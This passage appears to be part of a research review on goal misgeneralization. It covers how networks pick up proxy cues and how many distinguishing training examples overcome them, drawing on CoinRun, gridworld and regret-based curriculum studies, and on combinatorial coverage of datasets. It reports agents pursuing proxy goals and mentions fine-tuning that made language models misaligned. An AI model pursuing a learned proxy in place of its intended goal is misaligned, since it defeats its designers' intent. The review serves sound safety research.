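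Even the simplest case is harder to classify than it appears in the table. The CoinRun agent has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, it did so all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned "go right", while the critic had learned something closer to "be at the wall", which depends on where the wall is.

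### Which cue does a network learn?

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared several cues under controlled conditions by training networks on pictures of simple shapes in which colour, shape, size and other properties each predicted the label perfectly. Each property had three values, and the first value of one always appeared with the first value of the others, and so on. The training set was therefore a covering array of strength 1, like the rows 000 and 111 in the toy game.

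The networks overwhelmingly learned colour. On pictures that mixed the values, two of the three architectures classified by colour nearly 100% of the time and matched the other properties only at the chance rate of 33%. The third also picked up some size, shape and orientation. Scimeca and colleagues repeated the training ten times with different starting parameters and found little variation. They suggest that networks learn cues with short descriptions over others because far more parameter settings implement those cues.

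This is an example of simplicity bias, neural networks' tendency to learn simple functions even when more complicated ones fit the data as well or better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case, in which networks relied only on a simple, noisy feature even though every complex feature in the data was a much better predictor. Timing may matter too. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) proposes that a cue is more likely to shape later decisions if it is reliable early in training.

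The amount of data can also change which rule wins. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. With N examples, the cost of a rule in bits is

L + N × D

where L is the length of the rule's description and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed to make up for its imperfect predictions. Suppose a complicated rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple one but saves 0.1 bits per example. It becomes the cheaper choice after 10,000 examples.

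Marty and colleagues tested this with networks that classified images of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. In one version, networks switched from the digit's colour, an easy but unreliable cue, to its shape as the data grew. In another, they switched from shape to small watermarks that identified which environment an image came from. The watermarks predicted the training labels better than shape did, but a network had to memorize many patterns to use them. Across all the versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

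More data can therefore lead a network to learn a more complicated proxy, if that proxy fits the training data better than the objective does. This shouldn't happen in a crossed design with correct rewards, because the objective fits every row and a more complicated proxy can't fit better.

### What happens with missing combinations

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) left certain combinations of values out of the training data and examined which function the network learned. The results are easier to describe if we write the two values of a factor as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1. Exclusive-or then becomes multiplication, and any function of the factors can be written as a weighted sum of products of factors. The degree of a function is the number of factors in its longest product. "Get the coin" has degree 1, and the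 exclusive-or of the post and the background has degree 2.

One experiment with 15 factors closely matches the four-row table. Its training set contained all 16,384 configurations in which three particular factors multiply to +1. Those three factors can take only the four combinations in the table, so each always equals the product of the other two. The target was a weighted sum of their three pairwise products, but a weighted sum of the three single factors fitted the data equally well. A transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, learned the single factors almost exclusively.

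If reinforcement learning works the same way, an agent trained on the four-row table would probably learn to get the coin, because the exclusive-or proxy has a higher degree, even though it also earns full reward on that table. The same bias would hurt a designer whose objective was an exclusive-or, because the agent would learn the single-factor proxy instead.

Abbe and colleagues also prove that certain simpler models learn the lowest-degree function that fits the data. The tendency weakens when the target uses nearly all the factors, and it disappeared in one transformer variant when the relevant factors were at certain positions in the input. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found that it may also fail for factors with more than two values if they are coded as ordinary integers.

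Networks also tend to learn simple functions first. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) describes earlier findings that networks add complexity only as far as the data require. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar order in models trained on natural language. The models stopped improving on interactions among few words while still learning interactions among many.

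Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) come closest to reporting a distribution like NIST's in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*. They hid parts of an image or sentence and calculated how much of the network's output depended on particular groups of parts being present together. In well-trained networks, small groups accounted for most of the effect, and larger groups for progressively less. When training continued until the networks overfitted, the new interactions mostly involved medium-sized groups.

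*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports strong interactions at low and high orders and weak ones in between. This doesn't contradict the previous result, because the paper defines order differently, as the number of other parts of the input that are visible when the interaction between two parts is measured. Neither result gives the number a designer needs, because a patch of an image isn't a factor such as the coin's position, and both groups measured everything that contributes to a network's output, not just what makes the network fail.

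### Simple rules can use many factors

A rule can be simple for a network and still involve many factors. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), a transformer was trained on sequences of 20 bits to output 1 only if all of them were 1. The last five bits were always 1 in training, so a rule that ignored them would have fitted the data. Yet the transformer was right every time on test sequences with a single 0 among those five bits. It had apparently learned to detect a 0 anywhere in the sequence, which is a simple computation for a transformer even though it depends on all 20 bits. Abbe and colleagues regard this as a boundary case because every factor is relevant to the target.

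Networks can also combine many cues by adding them up. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each agreed with the label 95% of the time. Alavi measured how far each shortcut alone shifted the network's score for an image, and added up the shifts to predict accuracy when several shortcuts were misleading at once. The predictions accounted for almost all the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.996).

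Such a network combines evidence from several cues, which is why removing one shortcut can make another more harmful. Alavi also used photographs of birds in which both the background and a watermark predicted the type of bird. Randomizing only the background in training lowered accuracy on images with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, because the background could no longer help to counteract the watermark. Similarly, Scimeca and colleagues found that size became the dominant cue when they removed colour as a cue.

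Voting matters for coverage because a vote may fail only when many factors line up. Suppose an agent chooses between the two ends of a level by giving the coin's position a weight of 3 and each of four other cues a weight of 1. The agent then goes the wrong way only if all four cues point away from the coin, which happens in two of the 32 configurations. The other 30 contain every combination of values of any four factors, so only an array of strength 5 is certain to include a failure, even though the underlying score is a sum of single factors and so has degree 1.

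A tester who changes one factor at a time can miss such failures completely. When Alavi trained networks on images with eight shortcuts, changing any one shortcut rarely changed the network's answer. A test that looked for changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs.

Two crossed rows still rule out any vote that ignores the coin. The difficult case is a network that has learned the objective but also gives some weight to other cues.

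The number of factors also depends on how one describes the proxy. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) describes a shortcut made of noise that people can hardly see, spread across the whole image in a different pattern for each class. Described pixel by pixel, the noise involves a huge number of factors, but a designer who thought to list it could treat it as a single two-valued factor. Scimeca and colleagues may have encountered such a cue in photographs of faces, where age, gender and ethnicity together did not explain the network's perfect accuracy on images like those in training.

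### Language models

Language models bring associations from earlier training, so the designer's configurations aren't the only source of proxies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested such models in simple grid worlds. They always succeeded when they needed a key to open a door, but goal-like objects that had no use in the task also influenced them. The researchers suspect that the models associate keys with progress in games. The result resembles Keys and Chests, although nobody had trained these agents on levels where every key was useful.

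Training a language model to drop a proxy may replace it with another broad rule. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) concerns models trained to give the same answer whether or not the prompt suggests one. According to the title, the models followed cues less but didn't learn to be selective about them. A rule such as "ignore cues" has fewer conditions than "ignore cues unless they are informative", so the result fits the pattern of proxies that leave out a factor.

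Different models can also learn different things from the same data. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took checkpoints from a language model's pre-training and fine-tuned them on examples of insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. A count of factors for one model may therefore not apply to another, even if both are trained on the same examples.

### Why the known cases favour simple proxies

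A catalogue of noticed cases overrepresents simple proxies. The proxy "go right" fails in most levels where the coin has been moved, and anyone watching can describe the mistake. A proxy that fails for only one combination of six two-valued factors fails in one configuration out of 64, which looks like an occasional slip. Shah and colleagues also included a case only if they could attribute a goal to the model, that is, a non-trivial task that it performed almost perfectly, so a model that followed a complicated mixture of rules might not have qualified.

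Researchers also set up seven of the nine cases to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, while the other two, cultural transmission and InstructGPT, came from systems built for other purposes. Like the faults that researchers planted in the aircraft collision-avoidance module, the seven were created deliberately, so their simplicity partly reflects what the researchers thought of trying.

In CoinRun, Maze I, Keys and Chests and the linear expressions, the factor that mattered had only one value in training, so the data didn't even have strength-1 coverage. A proxy with no factors was enough for full reward, and the results can't show what the agents would have learned if pairwise coverage had ruled that proxy out. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that most evaluations check only whether a model avoids known shortcuts, but removing those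 can lead the model to unknown ones.

### How to measure the distribution

Langosco and colleagues leave to future work the question of which proxies agents are most likely to learn. To answer it with figures comparable to NIST's, experimenters must not choose the proxies in advance. They could build a game with 12 two-valued factors, which would have only 4,096 configurations, so they could test an agent on all of them. They would draw many training sets at random, some with no guaranteed coverage and others with coverage of strength 1, 2 or 3, and train several agents on each set. They would then test every agent on several levels from each configuration, excluding failures in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

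For each remaining failure, a program can search for the smallest set of factor values that reliably produces it. The size of that set is what NIST calls the number of conditions. "Go right" has one condition, because it fails whenever the coin is on the ledge, and the agent with four competing cues has five. For each strength of training set, the experimenters could report the percentage of failures that need at most one condition, at most two, and so on. The figures for strength 2 would show what remains after pairwise coverage, which can't be determined from the documented cases.

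Alavi's experiment with four shortcuts is close to this design. Alavi trained networks with every possible subset of the shortcuts randomized and tested them on all 16 combinations of misleading shortcuts. But Alavi chose the shortcuts and made each a strong predictor of the label. The networks also classified images instead of acting in an environment.

The larger study would still misdescribe any proxy that depends on something outside the 12 factors. The experimenters could estimate how common such proxies are by comparing levels generated from the same configuration. If an agent gets the coin in some of these levels and competently runs past it in others, its choice must depend on something other than the 12 factors, or on chance.

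## How often must distinguishing configurations appear in training?

The crossed design that refutes every proxy with at most five relevant factors may need 586 rows, and a conditional proxy may fail in only one of them. If every row supplies the same number of levels, an agent with that proxy still earns full reward in 99.8% of its training levels. Reinforcement learning usually updates the network after a batch of levels, and about 65% of batches of 256 would contain no level from that row. When a batch does contain one, the reward lost there is mixed with the reward lost to enemies and missed jumps in the other levels.

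### When training tolerates a proxy

Abdel Sadek and colleagues write α for the share of training levels that are distinguishing, and assume that the rest are non-distinguishing. They scale rewards so that an agent's return in any level lies between 0 and 1. Because training rarely finds the best possible policy, they assume only that the final policy's average return is within ε of the best.

They prove that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy meets this standard while pursuing the proxy in every level. The proof constructs such a policy. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, because whatever is best for the proxy there is also best for the true goal. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, which is no more than ε. If a share β of the levels after training are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy loses more than C in each of them, the same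 policy falls short of the best return by more than β × C.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for getting the coin and 0 for missing it, and training ends when its average return is within 0.02 of the best possible. If the coin is on the ledge in 1% of training levels, an agent that always goes right averages 0.99, which is close enough for training to end. If the coin is on the ledge in 90% of levels after training, the same agent averages 0.1.

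With ledge coins in 5% of training levels, the same agent averages 0.95 and no longer qualifies. But an agent that gets 60% of the ledge coins and runs past the rest averages 0.98 and still qualifies. In general, a qualifying agent's average loss in distinguishing levels can be as large as ε/α, which here is 0.4 when α is 5%, 0.2 when α is 10% and 0.04 when α is 50%. Raising α above ε can rule out an agent that always follows the proxy, but one that follows it some of the time can still qualify.

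The theorem is about which policies training permits, but the network's inductive biases determine which of those it learns. An agent may therefore learn the true goal even when α is below ε.

### How much variation the games needed

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different percentages of levels. They counted how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that ignores coins still bumps into some of them, so they compared the results with a baseline in which the coin was invisible. Random coins in 2% of training levels, the smallest nonzero percentage they tested, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and higher percentages reduced it further. At the 2% setting, the share of distinguishing levels was probably a little lower than 2%, since some random coins lie on the path of an agent that only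 runs right.

Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different network and training algorithm, and varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. In one version, the coin was always in the last 20% of the level, at one of three positions spaced 10% apart, so it was away from the very end in about two thirds of the levels. The agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. Shah and colleagues call this variation "mild diversity", but only the distance was small, since the coin was moved in most levels.

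Small displacements of the cheese from the corner didn't work as well in Langosco and colleagues' maze. In a similar experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the distinguishing levels had the cheese only within a square around the corner, and domain randomization failed for every size of square they tried.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured the effect of frequency more finely, in three gridworlds where a mouse moves through a maze. They trained agents with α at zero, at values from 0.001% to 10%, and at 100%, and tested them on 256 distinguishing levels:

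| Game | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | cheese in the top-left corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and went for the corner, the keys or the dish on distinguishing ones.

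An average can hide failures that depend on the configuration. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in a single maze and found that some agents had blind spots, positions where they did badly although they did well elsewhere.

The 1% figure for the dish depends on how visible the dish was. The agents saw the maze as a stack of grids showing where each kind of object was. The cheese had one grid, while the dish had six identical ones. When the dish also had only one, domain randomization was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels, but adding copies made it much more likely to fail. The rules of the game and α were the same in each comparison, so the share of distinguishing levels needed depends on how easily the network can detect the proxy.

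Training for longer also helped a little. With α at 0.1%, agents in the dish game gradually stopped misgeneralizing when training was extended from the usual 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. If levels last equally long, the longer run contains roughly 1.5 million steps in distinguishing levels, close to the 2 million in a 200-million-step run with α at 1%, so the total number of encounters may matter as well as the share. At lower values of α, the extra training brought diminishing returns.

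### Letting the agent's failures choose the levels

Domain randomization keeps α fixed. In regret-based environment design, an adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret is high, which can raise α during training.

The ideal version trains the agent to minimize its regret, the gap between its average return and the best possible, on the worst distribution of levels the adversary can find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the minimum has regret of at most ε on every distribution the adversary could have chosen. This holds because an agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the minimum is zero.

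The share α doesn't appear in this guarantee. With ε = 0.02, the agent loses at most 0.02 after training, whereas the coin-ignoring agent in the earlier example lost 0.9. The comparison is a little unfair, because keeping the loss within 0.02 is much harder on the worst possible distribution than on a fixed one.

A designer who gives extra weight to the rows with the lowest reward should first check that an agent can succeed in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had an adversary pick the levels where the agent got the least reward, and about 80% of the levels it chose were impossible, with walls between the mouse and the cheese. The agents failed even on ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem. No policy can do better on an impossible level, so its regret is zero.

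Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical methods, prioritized level replay (PLR) and ACCEL. PLR keeps a store of training levels, 4,096 in this case. It draws new levels from the generator, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest estimates. ACCEL also makes small edits to levels it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse, and keeps the edited levels that have high regret. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the edits as a way to search near high-regret levels instead of relying only on random sampling.

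With 1% distinguishing levels, where domain randomization failed in the corner game, both methods succeeded. When given exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every positive α tested, down to 0.001%. Computing exact regret requires the best possible score for each level, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtained with a separate program that solved every maze. In the corner and dish games, regret-based runs took about 80 minutes on one processor, compared with 40 for domain randomization.

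Most designers don't have a program that can solve every level. Without one, regret can be estimated as the agent's best score so far in a level minus its current average. This worked badly in the keys and chests environment, where domain randomization did better than ACCEL. The agent seldom scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so its best score there stayed low and the estimated regret was too small. As a result, the adversary selected too few of the levels the agent most needed.

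Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) also report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging levels. They propose an estimate that outperforms these, but they aim to improve general skill rather than prevent goal misgeneralization.

Another approach replaces regret with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts it, citing evidence that two common regret estimates correlate poorly with learnability. But learnability is zero in any level the agent never solves, as *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. If an agent always runs past coins on ledges, a method based on learnability would give no weight to levels where the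 coin is on a ledge. Abdel Sadek and colleagues know of no study of learnability and goal misgeneralization.

Even with perfect estimates, an adversary can't choose a level it can't produce. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese, so it could make more distinguishing levels from existing ones but couldn't create the first one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even with α = 0. A covering array could also supply the missing levels, since its rows include combinations that the usual generator never makes.

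### Rare examples and memorization

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that raising the weight of rare examples isn't always enough. Researchers divide the data into groups by label and proxy, and report accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. The Waterbirds dataset consists mostly of images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The distinguishing examples are the small minority of images that show a bird on the opposite background.

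In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) weighted the training examples so that every group counted equally. On celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlated with gender, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of its worst group. Larger networks made no errors on the training images, but their error rate on the worst group of new images rose above 60%.

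One explanation is that a large network can use the proxy for most images and memorize the few that contradict it. This takes less memorization than using a noisier feature and memorizing that feature's exceptions. Giving the contradictory images extra weight then has little effect, because the network already classifies them correctly.

Discarding majority examples until the groups were equal in size worked much better, because memorizing the minority was no longer an easy solution. Large networks trained on the balanced subset, which was less than 5% of the data, did about as well as small networks trained on all of it. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) makes a similar comparison on a toy problem, where reweighting succeeded only if training stopped at the right moment.

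A designer who gives a row more weight should therefore generate new levels from it instead of repeating old ones. This is easy in a procedurally generated game, where Shah and colleagues could draw on almost 100 million training levels. It is harder with a fixed set of fine-tuning examples, but the designer at least knows each example's group, because the factors define the groups. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) describes the lack of group labels as a main obstacle to balancing ordinary datasets.

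When groups are unlabelled, a program can try to find the minority examples. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), rebalancing on examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. The method flagged about twice as many examples as it should have, apparently with little harm. The size of the gain is uncertain because the result comes from one run on one dataset.

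Memorization also makes training scores misleading. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), networks often reached perfect accuracy on the minority groups in training but failed on new examples from the same groups, in the worst cases getting almost all of them wrong. Full training reward on a distinguishing row is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned the objective, unless the agent also succeeds on new levels from that row.

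### How prior training changes the share

A pretrained language model already uses some features more readily than others. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Learning Which Features Matter* by fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa to classify sentences. In each task, a grammatical rule and a superficial one fitted the examples equally well. For instance, the main verb might end in "-ing" in exactly the sentences that contained "the". They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the examples with ones that only the grammatical rule fitted.

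| Words of pretraining text | Share at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 1%, if at all |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already wins in some tasks at 0% |

These patterns hold overall across 20 tasks, but individual tasks varied. In one task, the superficial rule was whether a sentence appeared in title case, and the grammatical rule was whether it had an irregular past-tense verb. The most extensively pretrained model needed 10 distinguishing examples in 10,000, while the model pretrained on a billion words needed about 100.

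*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) reports similar variation in GPT-2 trained with rewards. In one task, the model had to continue a film review positively if the prompt gave a rating above 6 out of 10, and negatively otherwise. Initially, the word "review" appeared in every prompt with a high rating and in no others. The model wrote negative text for low-rated prompts containing the word only once they made up about 5% of all prompts.

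Another task needed 1% counterexamples, and none were needed when the intended feature was easiest to detect. The hardest task appeared to need 50%. Even then, the model's reward fell sharply on prompts that called for positive text, which suggests it may have learned to write negative text for every prompt.

Cruz and colleagues trained on only three of the four possible combinations of the intended feature and the proxy, whereas a covering array of strength 2 would have included all four. They left out prompts with the intended feature but without the proxy. For most tasks, the model did not reliably handle those prompts in testing, no matter how many examples of the other distinguishing combination, the proxy without the intended feature, the training included.

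A model's behaviour sometimes changes gradually with its training data instead of switching at a threshold. The Tülu 3 language model often adds "I hope it is correct" to answers to mathematics problems, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces this habit to a subset of the model's fine-tuning data. Changing the number of examples with and without the phrase changed how often the model used it. A small share of counterexamples might therefore make a model follow a proxy less often without stopping it entirely.

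The timing of the counterexamples may matter too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze and then, in most cases, a second one. Preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second. If the two targets shared a feature, such as their colour, the agents relied more on that feature and learned less about the second target's new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

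Brown and Young changed the goal between stages and did not test keeping one goal throughout while introducing the distinguishing levels late. Their results are still a reason to mix all the rows of a design from the start, because a proxy that an agent has already learned may slow its learning of the objective.

### Choosing a row's share

The shares of distinguishing configurations that worked in training range from 0.1% or less to about 10%, and in one task even 50% may have failed. A threshold measured in one game can't be a general rule, because the required share depends on how easily the network detects the proxy and the intended feature, how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy when it fails, what the network learned before, and how long training lasts.

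For a proxy that the designer takes seriously, a reasonable starting point is to have distinguishing configurations make up about 10% of training, because that was enough in all three gridworlds. A crossed design easily exceeds this share for substitute proxies, which fail in half the rows if the coin has two positions.

Conditional proxies are harder to expose often enough. No design can guarantee more than 12.5% for every proxy with three two-valued factors, and by the same argument the limit for b factors with v values each is 1/v^b:

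| Relevant factors, including the coin | Highest share a design can guarantee with two values per factor | With three values per factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 11% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.05% |

A 10% target is therefore possible for every proxy with up to three two-valued factors, and a 1% target for up to six. The 256-row crossed design meets the 10% target for three factors but the 20-row design doesn't, so the larger design is safer if its extra configurations are easy to build.

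The gridworld thresholds come from simple proxies such as "go to the corner", and nobody seems to have measured them for conditional proxies with several factors. Networks tend to learn simple rules first, so breaking a complicated proxy may take fewer counterexamples. That would help the designer, because distinguishing rows are rarest for complicated proxies.

If a proxy involves more factors than the table allows, the designer can give extra weight to a few suspected combinations or use regret to find the rows where the agent is failing. A pilot experiment can replace the 10% guess with a measurement. The designer makes one factor coincide with the objective, trains several agents, each with a different share of levels that break the coincidence, and tests them on new levels where the factor and the objective never coincide. The planted factor should be at least as conspicuous as any real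 proxy is likely to be, or the measured share will be too low.

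## What happens when combinatorial coverage is measured on machine-learning data?

Several groups have counted the combinations of values in ordinary datasets and checked whether models do worse on combinations that training lacked.

### Counting combinations

The t-way coverage of a dataset is the share of all possible combinations of values of t factors that appear in at least one example. A covering array of strength t has a t-way coverage of 1. Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, give an example with four animals:

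| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | no | yes | ocean |
| Wolf | yes | yes | woods |
| Otter | yes | yes | ocean |
| Owl | no | no | woods |

Three two-valued factors have 12 pairs of values, and the animals in the dataset cover 10 of them, so the two-way coverage is 10/12, or 0.83. The two missing pairs are egg-laying animals with hair and egg-laying animals in the ocean.

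Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) defined a related measure for comparing two datasets. Set-difference coverage is the share of the combinations in one dataset that the other lacks. For a test set T and a training set S,

SDCC(T, S) = (combinations in T but not in S) / (combinations in T)

A higher score means a larger gap, despite the name. Suppose the four animals are the training set, and the test set is an echidna (hair, eggs, woods) and a penguin (no hair, eggs, ocean). Two of the test animals' six pairs are missing from training, so SDCC(T, S) is 0.33. In the other direction, the test set lacks six of the ten training pairs, so SDCC(S, T) is 0.6.

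A set difference of zero doesn't rule out a proxy correlation. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training and test level, both sets are missing the same pairs, so the score is zero. Two-way coverage would reveal the gap because it compares the pairs in a set with all possible pairs.

### Rotated digits

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran an early test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotation angles.

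Cody and colleagues described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, its average brightness in four bands, and a learned factor with 25 values. The learned factor came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them. They reduced each compressed image to two numbers and divided the resulting square into 25 regions.

An image counts as covered if all six of its pairs of values appear among the upright digits.

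| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images | Training pairs missing from rotated images | Rotated pairs missing from training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 28% | 9% |

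The gap between covered and uncovered images at the same angle is the best evidence in the study, because the amount of rotation can't explain it. But the mix of digits might explain it: the digit is one of the factors, so the uncovered images may include more of the digits that are hard to recognize when turned. Comparing covered and uncovered images of the same digit would be fairer.

The combination seems to matter, not just the region. When Cody and colleagues counted every image in a region as uncovered if any image there was uncovered, the accuracy gap shrank from 25 percentage points to 11 at 30 degrees and reversed at 75 and 90 degrees.

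The correlation across angles is less convincing. As the angle grows, more training pairs disappear from the rotated images and accuracy falls, but anything else that changes steadily with rotation would correlate with accuracy just as well. A designer would worry more about pairs that occur in use but not in training, and their share stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy drops from 95% to 17%. Cody and colleagues also found no correlation without the learned factor, because loops and brightness hardly change when an image is rotated.

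They also compared two training sets. One network trained on 9,000 images rotated by 15 degrees, and another on 12,000 images split equally between 0, 15 and 30 degrees. They tested both networks on 30,000 images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The wider training set left 232 of these test images uncovered, compared with 1,337 for the single-angle set. The network trained on the wider set recognized 85% of its covered images, compared with 75% for the other network.

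The wider set was a third larger and included one of the test angles, 30 degrees. The study used only 10,000 MNIST images per angle, so the test apparently included the 4,000 images at that angle that the network had trained on.

The improvement could be explained just by the test images being closer to a training angle. The network trained on upright digits averaged 71% on images 15, 30 and 45 degrees from its training angle. The 15-degree network was tested at the same three distances and scored 73% overall. The three-angle network was tested on images 0, 15 or 30 degrees from the nearest training angle and scored 85%, while the upright network averaged 90% at those distances.

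Finally, Cody and colleagues fine-tuned the upright network on images rotated by 60, 75 or 90 degrees. Training only on uncovered images didn't improve accuracy. Mixing 50 or 100 uncovered images into a random sample made the network learn less from each image and lowered its best accuracy. Adding images from regions that contained uncovered ones, whether or not they were uncovered themselves, gave better results than random sampling alone. Cody and colleagues suggest that the uncovered images were isolated edge cases that distorted the boundaries between digits.

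### Aircraft in satellite images

*Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a summary by researchers at NIST and Virginia Tech, describes models that classify satellite images by whether they contain an aircraft. A model trained on 21,151 images lost accuracy on a second set of 10,849, but a model trained on the smaller set lost none on the larger one.

Slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), also titled *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the coverage figures. The larger set, from Southern California, contained 83% of all possible pairs of values, and the smaller set, from Northern California, contained 93%. The Southern set lacked 12% of the Northern pairs, while the Northern set lacked 2% of the Southern pairs. Testing the Southern-trained model on Northern data therefore involved more unfamiliar pairs than the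 reverse test, and that model was the one that lost accuracy.

The result comes from a single pair of regions, which may differ in other ways. It also conflicts with the digit experiment, where accuracy tracked the share of *training* pairs missing from the test images. By that measure the Northern model should have done worse, since 12% of its training pairs were missing from the Southern images. Researchers who can choose the direction of comparison after seeing the results have two chances to find a correlation.

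In a later experiment on aircraft images, researchers changed the training data to find out which metadata, such as the season or time of day, affect a model. For each combination of metadata values, they built a training set without it, trained a model from scratch, and compared the model's performance on test images with and without that combination. They kept the training set size and other training settings constant.

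Lanus and Freeman report that image resolution, biome and hour of day affected both precision (the share of detections that were correct) and recall (the share of aircraft found). Season affected only recall, and the tilt of the satellite's camera affected neither. The slides by Lanus and colleagues give p-values below 0.003 for biome and hour of day, but between 0.02 and 0.04 for the effects of resolution and of season on recall. With five factors and two measures, some p-values in that higher range could be due to chance.

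This is better evidence than a correlation between existing datasets, and a designer could use the same method in a pilot experiment. If leaving out a combination makes no difference, the larger array may not need to include the factors involved. But the pilot should measure whether the model follows a proxy, because a model that does may still have high average accuracy.

### Choosing which examples to add

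In active learning, a program chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. In *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023) gave priority to examples with many combinations that the labelled data lacked. They counted combinations of one to six factors, weighting each combination of t factors by 1/t. They tested the method on six small datasets with three kinds of model.

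Their tables show that coverage alone did worse than random choice in 13 of the 18 cases. They then multiplied each example's coverage score by the current model's uncertainty about it. This combined score did better than random choice in 14 cases and better than uncertainty alone in 14. It was most useful when data chosen for one model was used to train another. The gains were modest, at most about 6.5% over random choice, and each figure averages three runs on the same split of the data.

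Coverage also helped in the aircraft task. Lanus and Freeman cite an experiment that added a few images from the new region to the original training data. Choosing those images by set difference gave higher accuracy than choosing the same number at random. The aircraft model trained on both original and new images, whereas Cody and colleagues fine-tuned the digit network only on new ones. A designer who finds missing combinations should therefore probably add them to a broad training set rather than train on them alone.

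Some methods select representative examples instead of unfamiliar ones. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) defines coverage by how well the chosen points represent the data near them, and reports better results than existing methods when the labelling budget is small. Selecting points this way could leave out a rare combination that separates the objective from a proxy, because few examples lie near it.

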